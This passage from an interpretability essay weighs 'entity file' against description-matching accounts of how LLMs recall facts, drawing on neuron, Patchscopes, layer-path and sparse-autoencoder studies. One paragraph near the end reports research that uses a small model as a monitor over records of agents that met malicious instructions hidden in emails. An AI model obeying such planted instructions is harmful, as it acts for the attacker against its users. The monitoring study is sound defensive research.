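| Madrid | layer 2, 10473 | Atlético de Madrid | layer 2, 10473 |
| Japan | layer 1, 7726 | Empire of Japan | layer 1, 7726 |
| Troy | layer 2, 17460 | Helen of Troy | layer 2, 17460 |
| Mexico | layer 1, 977 | New Mexico | layer 4, 10866 |
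| Muhammad | layer 2, 18938 | Muhammad Ali | layer 1, 17041 |
| New York | layer 1, 11260 | New York City | layer 1, 1139 |

With over half a million neurons, three exact matches are not a coincidence. Japan and the Empire of Japan could match because the empire was an earlier form of the same state, but Madrid is a city, Atlético de Madrid is a football club, and Helen was a person. In each matching pair, the longer name ends with the shorter one, so both have the same last subject token. Muhammad and Muhammad Ali share only their first word, and they have different neurons. Mexico and New Mexico are the exception because they end in the same word but have different neurons, with New Mexico's three layers higher.

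The overlap follows the words in the names rather than the properties the entities share. If these neurons responded to clusters of properties, New York and New York City should be more likely to share one than a city and a football club. This is as much a problem for description matching as for the claim that each neuron stands for one individual.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that suggests why the last word matters so much. To get a model to put one of its own vectors into words, the researcher runs it on a name and saves the vector at the last token after some layer. The model then receives an unrelated prompt that lists a few subjects with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder, "x". The researcher replaces the vector at "x" with the saved one, and the model continues the pattern by describing whatever the vector represents.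 The model has no access to the original text at this stage, so everything specific to the name has to come through the saved vector.

They applied this to "Diana, Princess of Wales" in the model Vicuna 13B. With the vector from layer 1 or 2, the model generated a description of a country in the United Kingdom. The layer 4 vector produced a description of a title held by female sovereigns or queens consort, and the layer 5 vector produced one of the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales. The model described Diana herself only with the layer 6 vector. For "Alexander the Great", the descriptions were of Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and later Alexander. The vector at the last token apparently starts out representing the most familiar meaning of the last word, or something close to it, and incorporates the earlier words over several layers.

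If Qwen2.5-7B works in a similar way, layers 1 and 2 are too early for the model to have identified Helen of Troy. A neuron there would respond to "Troy", and later layers would work out that the name belongs to a person. This also fits the suppression test, which the shared neuron passed for Troy but failed for Helen of Troy. The shared neuron did pass for Atlético de Madrid, which makes sense if the model needs "Madrid" to recognise the club. Testing a control entity such as Donald Trump would not show that suppressing the neuron also harms recall about Madrid.

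Two patterns in the list also hint that many of these neurons respond to words rather than to specific entities. Among the 48 people, neurons passed the suppression test for 11 of the 16 with one-word names and 15 of the 32 with longer names, though these numbers are small. Several of the neurons that passed are for films and television series with everyday titles, including *Cars*, *Lost*, *Friends* and *Up*. Prompts of the form "The origin of Cars" don't indicate that the subject is a film, so a neuron that responds to all of them could just be responding to the word.

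*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, offers a possible explanation for how "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" could share a neuron. Cammarata followed neurons through training and found that they tend to start by detecting something simple and then add related patterns. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy" at all. A neuron that began with "Paris" could acquire foreign spellings in the same way, because they appear among similar words. It would then respond to several names for the city without ever having relied on a separate representation of it.

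For a one-word name with one famous bearer, a key to the word and a key to the individual would give the same results in every test so far. They would give different results when the same word appears in the names of several individuals. Judging by Madrid and Troy, some neurons are keys to a word's usual bearer, and the model must use something else to identify the club or Helen. That might be another neuron lower in the ranking or a combination of neurons. The combination could still be an entity key, or it could be a short description, such as "football club, Madrid".

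### Neurons with one job

The case for interpreting single neurons has become stronger since Arora and colleagues showed that circuits built from neurons can be as small as those built with sparse autoencoders and other trained tools for separating concepts. Researchers turned to these tools because neurons often respond to unrelated inputs, and until recently many would have thought it pointless to look for the meaning of a single neuron. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, if their positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that about another 7% have two related functions.

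Two of Cammarata's examples are neurons for particular entities. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Description matching predicts graded responses like these, because the more something has in common with the *Titanic*, the more active the neuron would be. But the weak responses may not matter much. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of another Qwen model, its loss rose by only 2.9%. If later layers respond to the Trump neuron only when it is strongly active, it could work as a key despite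 its weak response to the hats.

A neuron that seems to represent one concept may correspond to a name rather than to any one individual. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the output for two unrelated facts, one about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. This neuron is near the end of the network and helps to write the answer, so it isn't a candidate for a subject's key.

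In work done through an Anthropic fellowship, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although most of them represent something related to the fact. Neurons can therefore be interpretable even when recall depends on many of them. The need to change many neurons is consistent with the injection test in Llama-3.1-8B, which only 5 of 40 neurons passed. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Goodfire by inneratom-ai (2026), reports that the smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 active neurons per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. The largest needs about 286,000, although this is a smaller share of its total. An entity cell would be one of these thousands of neurons, and most of the others would have to help recognise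 the subject and supply its attributes.

### Many paths to one fact

Hochman and colleagues asked how much of that work a given fact requires. They took 2,000 facts that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B each completed correctly, and looked for the layers that the subject's vector had to pass through.

Their method starts with an operation called locking. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they save the vectors at Merkel's name after a certain layer and copy them into all later layers at the same positions. The later layers can read these vectors but can't change them. The lowest layer at which the model still answers "German" is the point where the name needs no more processing for this fact. This point comes early, on average at layer 4.61 of 32 in Llama and layer 7.97 of 36 in Qwen.

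They then looked for layers below that point that the model didn't need. They passed the vectors for Merkel directly from one layer to a higher one and filled the skipped layers with vectors for Bill Gates, so that any information leaking from those layers would favour "English". In their illustration, a jump from the embedding to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", but a jump to layer 4 preserves "German". They therefore keep layer 4 and look for the longest jump from there that still preserves "German". The layers that remain at the end of the search form the minimal path for this fact.

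The average path had 5.91 steps in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the embedding as a step. About a third of the paths in Llama and nearly four fifths of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer. So recalling a fact usually needs several layers, which are not always adjacent.

When the researchers continued the search past the point found by locking, they found a different path to the same answer for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternative paths ended much later, around layers 14 and 18 on average, and made far longer jumps. In about a third of cases, the researchers could join the start of one path to the end of another and still get the right answer. Hochman and colleagues caution that these paths appear when someone intervenes in the network, and that it is unclear whether the model uses them in a normal run. The alternative paths also ended about three layers later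 when the skipped layers contained an earlier state of Merkel's own vector instead of data about Gates, so where they end depends partly on the method.

Other paths to the same fact weaken the case for a single key. If the model can reach "German" by a path that skips the layer with Merkel's neuron, it can recall the fact without that neuron.

### Why a missing name proves little

Hochman and colleagues used the Patchscopes method for the test mentioned earlier. The model could write out the subject's full name on only 12.9% of the main paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen, and on 9.1% of the alternative paths in Llama and 6.6% in Qwen.

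These figures are low for a supposed identity state, but the method can fail to detect one that is there. When the researcher inserts a vector at "x" in a higher layer, the lower layers at that position still contain information about the letter x, which the model can use when generating later tokens. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that this contaminates the output. For 200 very popular and 200 obscure entities, the generated descriptions became more similar to Wikipedia's over the first five layers and then slowly less similar, although there is no obvious reason for the model to lose information about the subject after layer 5. They also warn that a successful description may include information that the vector did not contain, because the layers above the patch may add it.

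Using a trained vector as the prompt gets much better results. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, gave a model the vector from the last token of a name, along with an extra vector trained to make the model write out the name. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, mostly from vectors in the middle layers. The figure was only 9% for arbitrary three-token sequences, so the method depends on something that models do with names but not with just any sequence of tokens. The 65% is not directly comparable with the results for Llama and Qwen, because the models and names were different and because the minimal paths usually end before the middle layers. But it shows that a vector can contain a name that a fixed prompt fails to extract.

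An entity key need not let the model spell out the name. A model can usually look back and copy the name from the text, so it has little need to store all of it at the last token. When Morand and colleagues gave the model Phi-2 the original sentence as well, its accuracy rose from 64% to 93%. They also count "New York City" as a failure if the original text had "NYC", even though the model has identified the right city.

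### Whether the two studies conflict

The two findings are largely compatible, even though Yona and colleagues appear to have found a compact point of access and Hochman and colleagues found a process spread over many layers. In the injection test, all the layers above the neuron still process the vector at X, and they may be essential to the result. A neuron in layer 2 could identify Obama, and the next few layers could then add his wife, party and birthplace, so the path to each fact would still have several steps. Yona and colleagues themselves describe the neurons as a way into circuits spread across the network.

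The two studies' results also agree for the models examined in both, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, where alternative paths are common and the evidence for entity cells is weak. The strong evidence comes from Qwen2.5-7B, but nobody has reported a search for minimal paths in that model. It might depend more on single neurons than the others do.

They do conflict over whether any single neuron is necessary for recalling a fact. If most facts can be reached by a path that avoids a given early layer, no neuron in that layer is necessary for recalling those facts. The suppression test does not refute this, since a neuron that works against the right answer could disrupt the other paths too.

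One experiment in Qwen2.5-7B could settle the question. It would use entities whose neurons passed both tests and about which the model can recall at least five facts. At the tokens of the name, the subject's vector would skip the layer that contains the neuron, and that layer would hold data about a different entity, as in the search for minimal paths. The researcher would record which facts the model could still recall. In a second run, the researcher would add back only this neuron's contribution, at its normal strength, and compare the effect with that of equally large contributions from other neurons in the layer.

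If the model loses all five facts about Obama when it skips the layer and regains all five with the neuron, the neuron is his key, at least in this model. If it can still recall the facts without the layer, the neuron is one of several ways to reach them, as the alternative paths suggest. If it regains the name of his wife but not his birthplace, the neuron probably either supplies some of the facts itself or is only part of a key spread across several neurons.

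Running the same procedure on Madrid and Atlético de Madrid would help show whether a neuron responds to the entity or to its name. If neuron 10473 restored facts about the city after "Madrid" and facts about the club after "Atlético de Madrid", it would be necessary for both, and whatever distinguishes the club from the city would have to be elsewhere in the vector.

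## What sparse autoencoder features add

A search that scores neurons one at a time would miss an entity key spread across several neurons. Such a key would still be a direction in the residual stream, because neurons that are active together in fixed proportions always add the same direction. To find such directions, researchers train a small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activation vectors of a finished language model. The SAE rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. A feature that is active mainly when the text concerns one individual is a natural candidate for that individual's key.

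A file is supposed to last, and a feature can last in three ways:

- across wordings and languages, if it is active for the same individual under different names and in different scripts
- along a text, if it stays active or leaves a trace at the tokens after the name
- across dictionaries, if a second SAE contains it too, after retraining or with more features

None of these properties guarantees the others. A feature could respond to the Golden Gate Bridge in every language but stop activating at the next word and have no counterpart in a larger dictionary.

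### How an SAE rewrites a vector

For a vector *x*, the SAE produces a reconstruction *x̂*:

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, *f*ᵢ is its activation, and *b* is a constant offset. The SAE's encoder calculates each activation from *x* with its own set of weights and replaces negative results with zero, so these weights determine when a feature is active. The decoder holds the directions, which are what the features contribute when they are active.

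Take a toy model whose vectors have three numbers, and a dictionary of three features: "scientist" (1, 0, 0), "from Germany" (0, 1, 0) and "famous" (0, 0, 1). Let *b* be zero. Suppose the vector at "Einstein" is (1.1, 1, 0.9) and the encoder sets all three activations to 1:

*x̂* = 1 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1)

The squared error is 0.1² + 0² + 0.1² = 0.02. For Marie Curie, "from Germany" would stay at zero. Training minimises this error together with a penalty on activity. When every direction has length 1, the quantity to minimise is:

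loss = squared error + *s* × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The constant *s* sets how strongly training penalizes active features. Without this penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features for every vector, and listing them would not help explain the vector.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the vectors, so up to 35% was missing, and an entity key could be in the missing part.

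*Scaling Monosemanticity* (republished 2026) reports that most features do not correspond to single neurons. In a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers.

### One feature for many wordings

The best-known feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity* responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge. When the researchers gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, this feature had a higher average activation than any other in each language. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. This is good evidence that the feature persists across wordings and languages.

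At "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the four most active features after the one for the Golden Gate Bridge itself respond to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to the names of landmarks. The vector at the name therefore contains something like a label for the individual bridge, along with information about the wording and the categories the bridge belongs to. In the file account, the label could be the key, and the other information would just accompany it. A descriptivist would count the label as one more property in the bundle.

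Other features respond to both the names and descriptions of particular people, including Einstein, Abraham Lincoln and Amelia Earhart. One passage that activates the Earhart feature mentions a disappearance in 1937 during an attempt to circle the globe. But attention can carry information from a name earlier in such a passage to later tokens, so these examples do not show that the description alone would have activated the feature.

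The researchers tested whether the model uses the bridge feature by fixing its activation at ten times the highest value they had observed. Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, so later layers evidently respond to this direction. The experiment does not show whether the direction is a key for looking up facts about the bridge or already contains those facts, because a direction that included "San Francisco", "suspension bridge" and "orange" would also make the model keep mentioning the bridge.

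One experiment compares the effects of individual features on a model's answers about Kobe Bryant, who played basketball for the Los Angeles Lakers. The first prompt was "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The researchers set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much this lowered the score of the correct answer, "Sacramento", relative to "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. The researchers then changed the question to the biggest rival of Bryant's team. This time the features for Bryant and the Lakers had the largest effects, and those for California and Los Angeles had little effect.

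This is the expected result if the Bryant feature opened a file and the others were entries in it, since an entry should matter only when it is needed to answer the question. It is also a better result than the Google DeepMind team got with single neurons for Michael Jordan. However, both questions about Bryant depend on his team, so a feature that contained only "played for the Lakers" would have mattered for both. A question about his birthplace or his wife would have been a stronger test. The researchers also describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked.

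In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced one entity's features with another's in a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a related tool called a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE reconstructs a vector, whereas a transcoder learns to reproduce what the MLP layers do to it, which lets researchers trace how one feature activates another. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

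Some replacements needed a stronger intervention, and in those cases the substitute was not a US state. The later steps apparently work best with a substitute from the expected category. An arbitrary file number would have no category, so the features must include some description, either as the key or beside it. Because the researchers swapped whole groups of features, any information about capitals in those groups changed along with whatever identifies the state.

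Lindsey and colleagues also found that features shared between languages make up a larger part of the computation in the middle of Claude 3.5 Haiku than at its beginning and end. When they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features they had classed as multilingual were active in all three versions. These features stand for general concepts, but it is less certain that names in two languages always lead to the same store of facts. In *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a small study posted on a forum, the most likely continuation for the location of the Eiffel Tower was "Paris" in English (47%) but "Dubai" in Arabic (32%). Both names may lead to the same store and the error may arise later, when the model reads from it, since *Paths Not Taken* found that a model can fail to use its English extraction heads in other languages.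 The Arabic name may instead lead somewhere else.

### Known, but not as whom

The recognition signals in *Do I Know This Entity?* are SAE features too. The experiments used basketball players, films, cities and songs, mainly with the models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. An entity counted as known if the model gave at least two of its attributes correctly, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each SAE feature at the last subject token, the researchers calculated:

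separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

They reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown entities. They ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four entity types, so a feature that worked only for athletes could not rank highly. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers, around layer 9 of 26 in the smaller model.

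The selected "known" feature is active for LeBron James, San Francisco and the film *12 Angry Men*. The corresponding "unknown" feature is active for invented names such as "Wilson Brown" and for near misses such as "20 Angry Men", the song "Turquoise Submarine" and "Michael Joordan". In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same entity cell. These findings come from different models, but both could hold in one model, because an entity cell could respond to a garbled name while later layers still treated the name as unfamiliar.

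Both features affect whether the model answers. The researchers tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined almost every question, and it also declined one about a famous basketball player. When they altered the weights so that no layer could write in the "unknown" direction, refusals became much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to make up facts about the fictional Wilson Brown. These pushes were large, about twice the length of the vector itself, and the researchers compared them with random features at the same strength. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

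These features change the attention of extraction heads, including two, in layers 18 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, that normally attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. So the features help determine how much a head reads from the subject's vector, but the information it extracts depends on the rest of the vector.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the steps before a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for being unable to answer are active by default whenever a user asks a question. An unfamiliar name, such as "Michael Batkin", leaves them on. "Michael Jordan" activates features for Jordan, which activate general features for a known entity or a known answer. These general features suppress the refusal. When the researchers activated the general features on a question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess.

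A "known" feature therefore signals that the model has stored facts about a subject, without identifying the subject. The same feature activates for LeBron James and San Francisco. In Batkin's case, the feature was active even though the model had no stored facts about him, and the model gave an answer anyway.

A feature that marks a name as known does not guarantee that the model has stored the fact in question. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the "known" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It had apparently recognised the name without having stored a paper by him, and guessed one that suited a specialist in neural networks. The guess looks like description matching, but the model made it after recognising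 the name, when it had no stored paper to retrieve.

Both accounts can explain the feature that marks a subject as known. It could show that the name has led to a file, as in the file account, or that the best match has scored above a threshold, as in the description account. The two accounts would differ on the features for Jordan, which come before this one in Haiku.

The forum study of Gemma 2 2B looked for features of this kind, but it provides only weak evidence about individuals. It found 4,697 transcoder features that were active for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" but not for the same prompt about Michael Batkin. Adding them to the Batkin prompt at twice their normal strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, which made it the top answer, but at five times normal strength the probability fell to 1.6%. Unlike the general features in Haiku, these led to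 Jordan's own sport. But thousands of features taken from a prompt about Jordan probably include "basketball" itself, so adding them may have copied the answer along with any key. Removing the same features from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" by 30 percentage points, but removing as many random features lowered it by 29.

A replication on a larger, newer model also complicates the causal account of "known" features. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino trained an SAE on Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model with 27 billion weights. The best feature, in layer 31, separated known from unknown entities with a score of 0.814, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier on the vectors scored 0.887, but the difference was not statistically reliable. The pattern from Gemma therefore reappeared, though the SAE detected it no better than the simple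 classifier did.

Steering with a single feature did not change whether the model declined to answer. Vicentino then removed the 200 top-ranked features together, about 0.3% of the dictionary, which had a far larger effect than removing 200 random features. For known entities, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct ones fell from 8% to zero. Vicentino interprets this to mean that the features belong to a circuit for inventing answers and cannot be used to adjust the model's caution, although the effect had at first looked like control over refusals.

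The 8% baseline is low for entities that count as known, so the experiment could reveal little about damage to correct recall. It does show that a feature can track whether the model knows an entity without controlling how the model responds. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues found that activating Haiku's features for unknown names was not enough to make it decline a question about Jordan.

### Persistence along a text

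A standard SAE treats each token separately, but a text may discuss one person for several pages. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, first checked whether ordinary features have a lasting effect on later vectors. After a feature had been active, the vectors at the following tokens still pointed partly in its direction. This effect faded more slowly in natural documents than in sequences of sentences from different documents. The comparison cannot show what sustains the effect, because mixing sentences from different documents interrupts both the topic and the discussion of any particular person.

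They then built an SAE that carries information forward. Each feature has a token-by-token activation, *a*(*t*), and a state, *h*(*t*), from which the decoder reconstructs the vector:

*h*(*t*) = λ*h*(*t*−1) + (1−λ)*a*(*t*)

The SAE learns a value of λ between 0 and 0.999 for each feature. At λ = 0, the state is just the current activation. As λ increases, the state keeps more of its past and takes in less of the present. If a feature is active once and then silent, its state shrinks by a factor of λ at every token, so the number of tokens *n* after which half is left satisfies λⁿ = 1/2, which gives:

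*n* = ln(1/2) / ln(λ)

For λ = 0.99, that is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 tokens. The table assumes a single activation of 1, starting from a state of zero:

| λ | State at the activation | Tokens until the state halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.918 | 0.082 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 69 |

A feature with a long memory therefore responds very weakly to a single mention, such as a name that occurs once and is then replaced by "she". It suits information that many words in a passage support, such as the passage's topic.

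The middle row shows a real feature from Gemma 2 2B that responds to cosmology. Luo and colleagues call it a slow feature, meaning that it is among the 1% with the highest λ. Other slow features respond to ethnic discrimination, research on cancer in whole populations, and high-performance cars. The fast features, the half with the lowest λ, tend to respond to short strings such as "U.S. Pat. No." or the word "function" in computer code. Faster features are also more active on nouns, and slower ones on punctuation and conjunctions. Names are nouns, so a feature for one individual may well be fast.

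To study what they call the subject of a text, Luo and colleagues joined passages from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 academic fields, and trained a simple classifier to predict each token's field from the SAE's states. Their main result was that the classifier did nearly as well with the slowest features as with features selected using the correct field labels. In one sequence that moved from biology to physics, business ethics and politics, the states of the slow features were similar within each passage and changed when the field changed.

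"Subject" here means an academic subject, such as astronomy or abstract algebra, not the individual a sentence is about. A text's topic and the individual it describes can change independently. A passage on basketball can turn from Michael Jordan to Tim Duncan, and a biography of Jordan can move from basketball to his season in minor-league baseball and then to his film *Space Jam*. The results for slow features support the view that features for topics persist along a text, but they leave open whether features for individuals do.

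One could extend the method to individuals by joining passages about different players of the same sport, and separately joining passages about the same player in different sports. Slow states that changed only with the player would be tracking the person, while states that changed only with the sport would be tracking only the topic.

Luo and colleagues also tested how long features carry a signal of a malicious instruction. They had Gemma 2 2B, acting as a monitor, read records of AI agents that had come across such an instruction in an email or another source but had not carried it out. The states of the slow features still carried a signal of the instruction up to 350 tokens later, when the signal from fast features had fallen towards chance. A half-life of eight tokens is too short to explain this, and they suggest that part of the signal comes from the same features becoming active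 again, because the model's later vectors still contain information about the earlier text.

For an individual, a feature's return at the next mention would matter more than how slowly it fades. A file does not have to stay open between mentions, as long as the next mention opens the same one. An attention head can also attend to the earlier name, so a model could follow one person through a long passage with features that are active only briefly. A state that lasted for hundreds of tokens might be a temporary record of what the text said about the person, which the model could keep even for someone it knew nothing about.

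### When the dictionary changes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 1 million features, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, has one feature for San Francisco. An SAE with 4 million features has two, and one with 34 million has eleven. Interpretability researchers call this finer division feature splitting. The language model is the same throughout, so we cannot infer from the number of features how many representations of San Francisco it has. A person with two mental files on one man can merge them after learning that both are about him, but here the number changes because someone trained a larger SAE.

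Some entities have no feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* found features for only about 60% of them in its largest dictionary. Whether a concept gets its own feature depends heavily on how often it appears in the training text. The paper estimates that a dictionary would need roughly a billion working features to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a key for that entity.

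A combination of features can also represent an entity that lacks its own feature. The paper notes that a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together be enough to specify New York City. This combination is a definite description in Russell's sense, expressed by two feature directions.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAE dictionaries more systematically. They worked mainly with the smallest version of GPT-2 and dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice. They found features of both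 kinds, and some of the second kind each closely resembled several features in the smaller dictionary.

Larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may learn features for combinations because training penalises active features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and shape, and needs two of them for a blue square. A large one can give each of the nine combinations its own feature and needs only one. The nine features add no information, but they lower the penalty because fewer are active at once.

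In the toy model of Einstein, "scientist", "from Germany" and "famous" each had an activation of 1, so the penalty was 3*s*. Adding an Einstein feature with the unit-length direction (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) lowers the penalty to 1.73*s*, because a single activation of 1.73 reconstructs the same vector, (1, 1, 1). If Einstein comes up often enough, training favors creating this feature in a large SAE even if the language model represents him only as a famous scientist from Germany.

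Persistence across dictionaries is thus the least supported kind. A different dictionary can split a feature, omit it or build it from others. This is weak evidence against lasting files in the model, because only the dictionary has changed. But finding a feature for Einstein in one dictionary is not enough to show that the feature is a key to his file.

### The parts of the Einstein feature

Leask and colleagues also broke features into parts by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE rewrote each feature as a sum of a few more general ones, many of which resemble features in SAEs with smaller dictionaries. The direction of a feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. This differs from feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature, such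 as one for San Francisco, with several specific ones.

This example fits the descriptivist view well, because what looked like a label for one man can be read as a description whose parts also apply to other people. A feature that responds to him under several names would not rule out this reading, because all those names could call up the same properties. The features for Bryant and Jordan might also split into parts that apply to other people.

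The named parts cannot be the whole of it, however. Max Planck was also a famous German scientist, and a model that had only these three parts would give Planck and Einstein the same direction. The full decomposition has further parts, and a meta-SAE, like any SAE, leaves something out. With *e* for the direction of the Einstein feature and *r* for whatever the parts do not cover:

*e* = *p*₁ scientist + *p*₂ Germany + *p*₃ famous person + … + *r*

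If *r* is only noise, the other parts must distinguish Einstein from Planck, perhaps by including more properties, such as a link to relativity. But *r* might also contain an entity key, like the term *k* left after subtracting every attribute from a subject's vector. The dictionary comparison offers a way to check. If adding the Einstein feature improves a dictionary that already contains all of the feature's general parts, the feature carries something those parts lack.

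File theorists can also reply that the parts of a feature's direction need not be the conditions that activate the feature. This reply would hold even if *r* were zero. The meta-SAE decomposes the decoder direction, which is what the feature contributes once it is active. The encoder weights determine when the feature becomes active, and they can be quite different from the decoder direction. Similarly, decomposing the output of the idealised neuron for Michael Jordan would yield "basketball" and "Chicago", but this would not show that the neuron responds to basketball players from Chicago.

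The closest example from philosophy is John Perry's teacher, whose card on a new student records that she wore a red sweater. The card would still be about her if she had worn a blue one. De Mestral, by contrast, could not give up "the inventor of the zip" and keep his file. A list of a file's contents therefore does not show which entries, if any, determine whom the file is about.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature that seems to detect one person is not conclusive evidence that the model keeps a file on that person. The language model does not use the SAE's encoder. Its later layers receive only the vector, and if that vector is a sum of properties, they can respond only to properties. A descriptivist can add that a neuron that activates only when "scientist", "Germany" and "relativity" are all present is matching a description, even if it looks like a detector for one man. The file theorist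 needs evidence about how the model itself uses the parts of the vector.

Changing the features would test whether the model uses them to identify the subject. A researcher could subtract the "Germany" feature from the vector at "Einstein" and ask for facts that do not depend on it, such as the name of his first wife. If "Germany" is only an entry in a file, the model should get his country wrong but still name Mileva Marić. If it is a condition for finding the facts, the model should become more likely to answer about someone else. A description made of many weighted properties may still match without one of them, so the researcher would then remove the other features one at a time until only the remainder, *r*, was left. The researcher could also add the same features, without *r*, to the vector at a neutral placeholder. If this were enough to bring up facts that are true only of Einstein,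 the description would be serving as the key. If the model instead named Planck's wife or gave an answer that fit a generic scientist, and adding *r* brought back the facts about Einstein, *r* would be the key.

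## When the subject is described and not named

A researcher can also avoid editing vectors by writing a description in the prompt in place of the name. "The singer of 'Superstition'" identifies Stevie Wonder as reliably as his name does. If recall works by matching properties, the model should recall facts about him roughly as well from the description as from the name. If a name instead triggers an entity key, the model must first convert the description into that key, which takes extra steps and can fail.

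Even a model that matches descriptions might do somewhat worse with this description than with the name, because the name may call up several properties and the description supplies only one. A large gap would be harder to reconcile with description matching, since a property that only one person has should be enough to identify him.

### The mother of the singer of "Superstition"

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues studied prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The answer, Lula, depends on two facts, or hops: Stevie Wonder sang the song, and Lula is his mother. Wonder, whom the prompt never names, is the bridge entity that connects the two facts.

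On the file account, the model would proceed like this:

1. Early layers look up the song at the last token of its title.
2. The model extracts the singer from what it has stored about the song. It can do so at the same token, because "the singer of" comes before the title.
3. The result serves as Stevie Wonder's key, and does more than make his name a likely next word.
4. The key gives access to the facts about him, and attention heads bring his mother's name to "is".

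Description matching needs fewer steps because no intermediate state has to represent Stevie Wonder. The vector at the end of the title would represent "sang 'Superstition'" and match what the model has stored about the singer, and the heads would then retrieve his mother's name. A model could also answer correctly without using either route if its training text often mentioned the song and Lula together, in which case the answer would not be evidence for either account.

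To find out whether Wonder becomes available inside the model, Yang and colleagues defined an internal entity recall score. They take the vector *x*(ℓ) at the last token of the description after layer ℓ, and convert it into next-token probabilities as if it came from the final layer:

recall score = log softmax(norm(*x*(ℓ)) *U*), read at the first token of "Stevie Wonder"

Here *U* is the matrix the model uses to score its vocabulary, and "norm" is the rescaling it applies before scoring. If the probability of that first token rises from 0.001 to 0.004, the score rises from −6.9 to −5.5.

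A single score means little, so the researchers compared prompts. If they replace "Superstition" with "Thriller", or "the singer of" with "a plagiarist of", the description no longer fits Wonder and the score should be lower. For the second hop, they nudged the vector in the direction that raises the score fastest. They then checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They ran these tests on 45,595 prompts in three sizes of the model LLaMA-2. The table gives the share of prompts that passed at the best layer, where chance is 50%:

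| Test | 7 billion weights | 13 billion | 70 billion |
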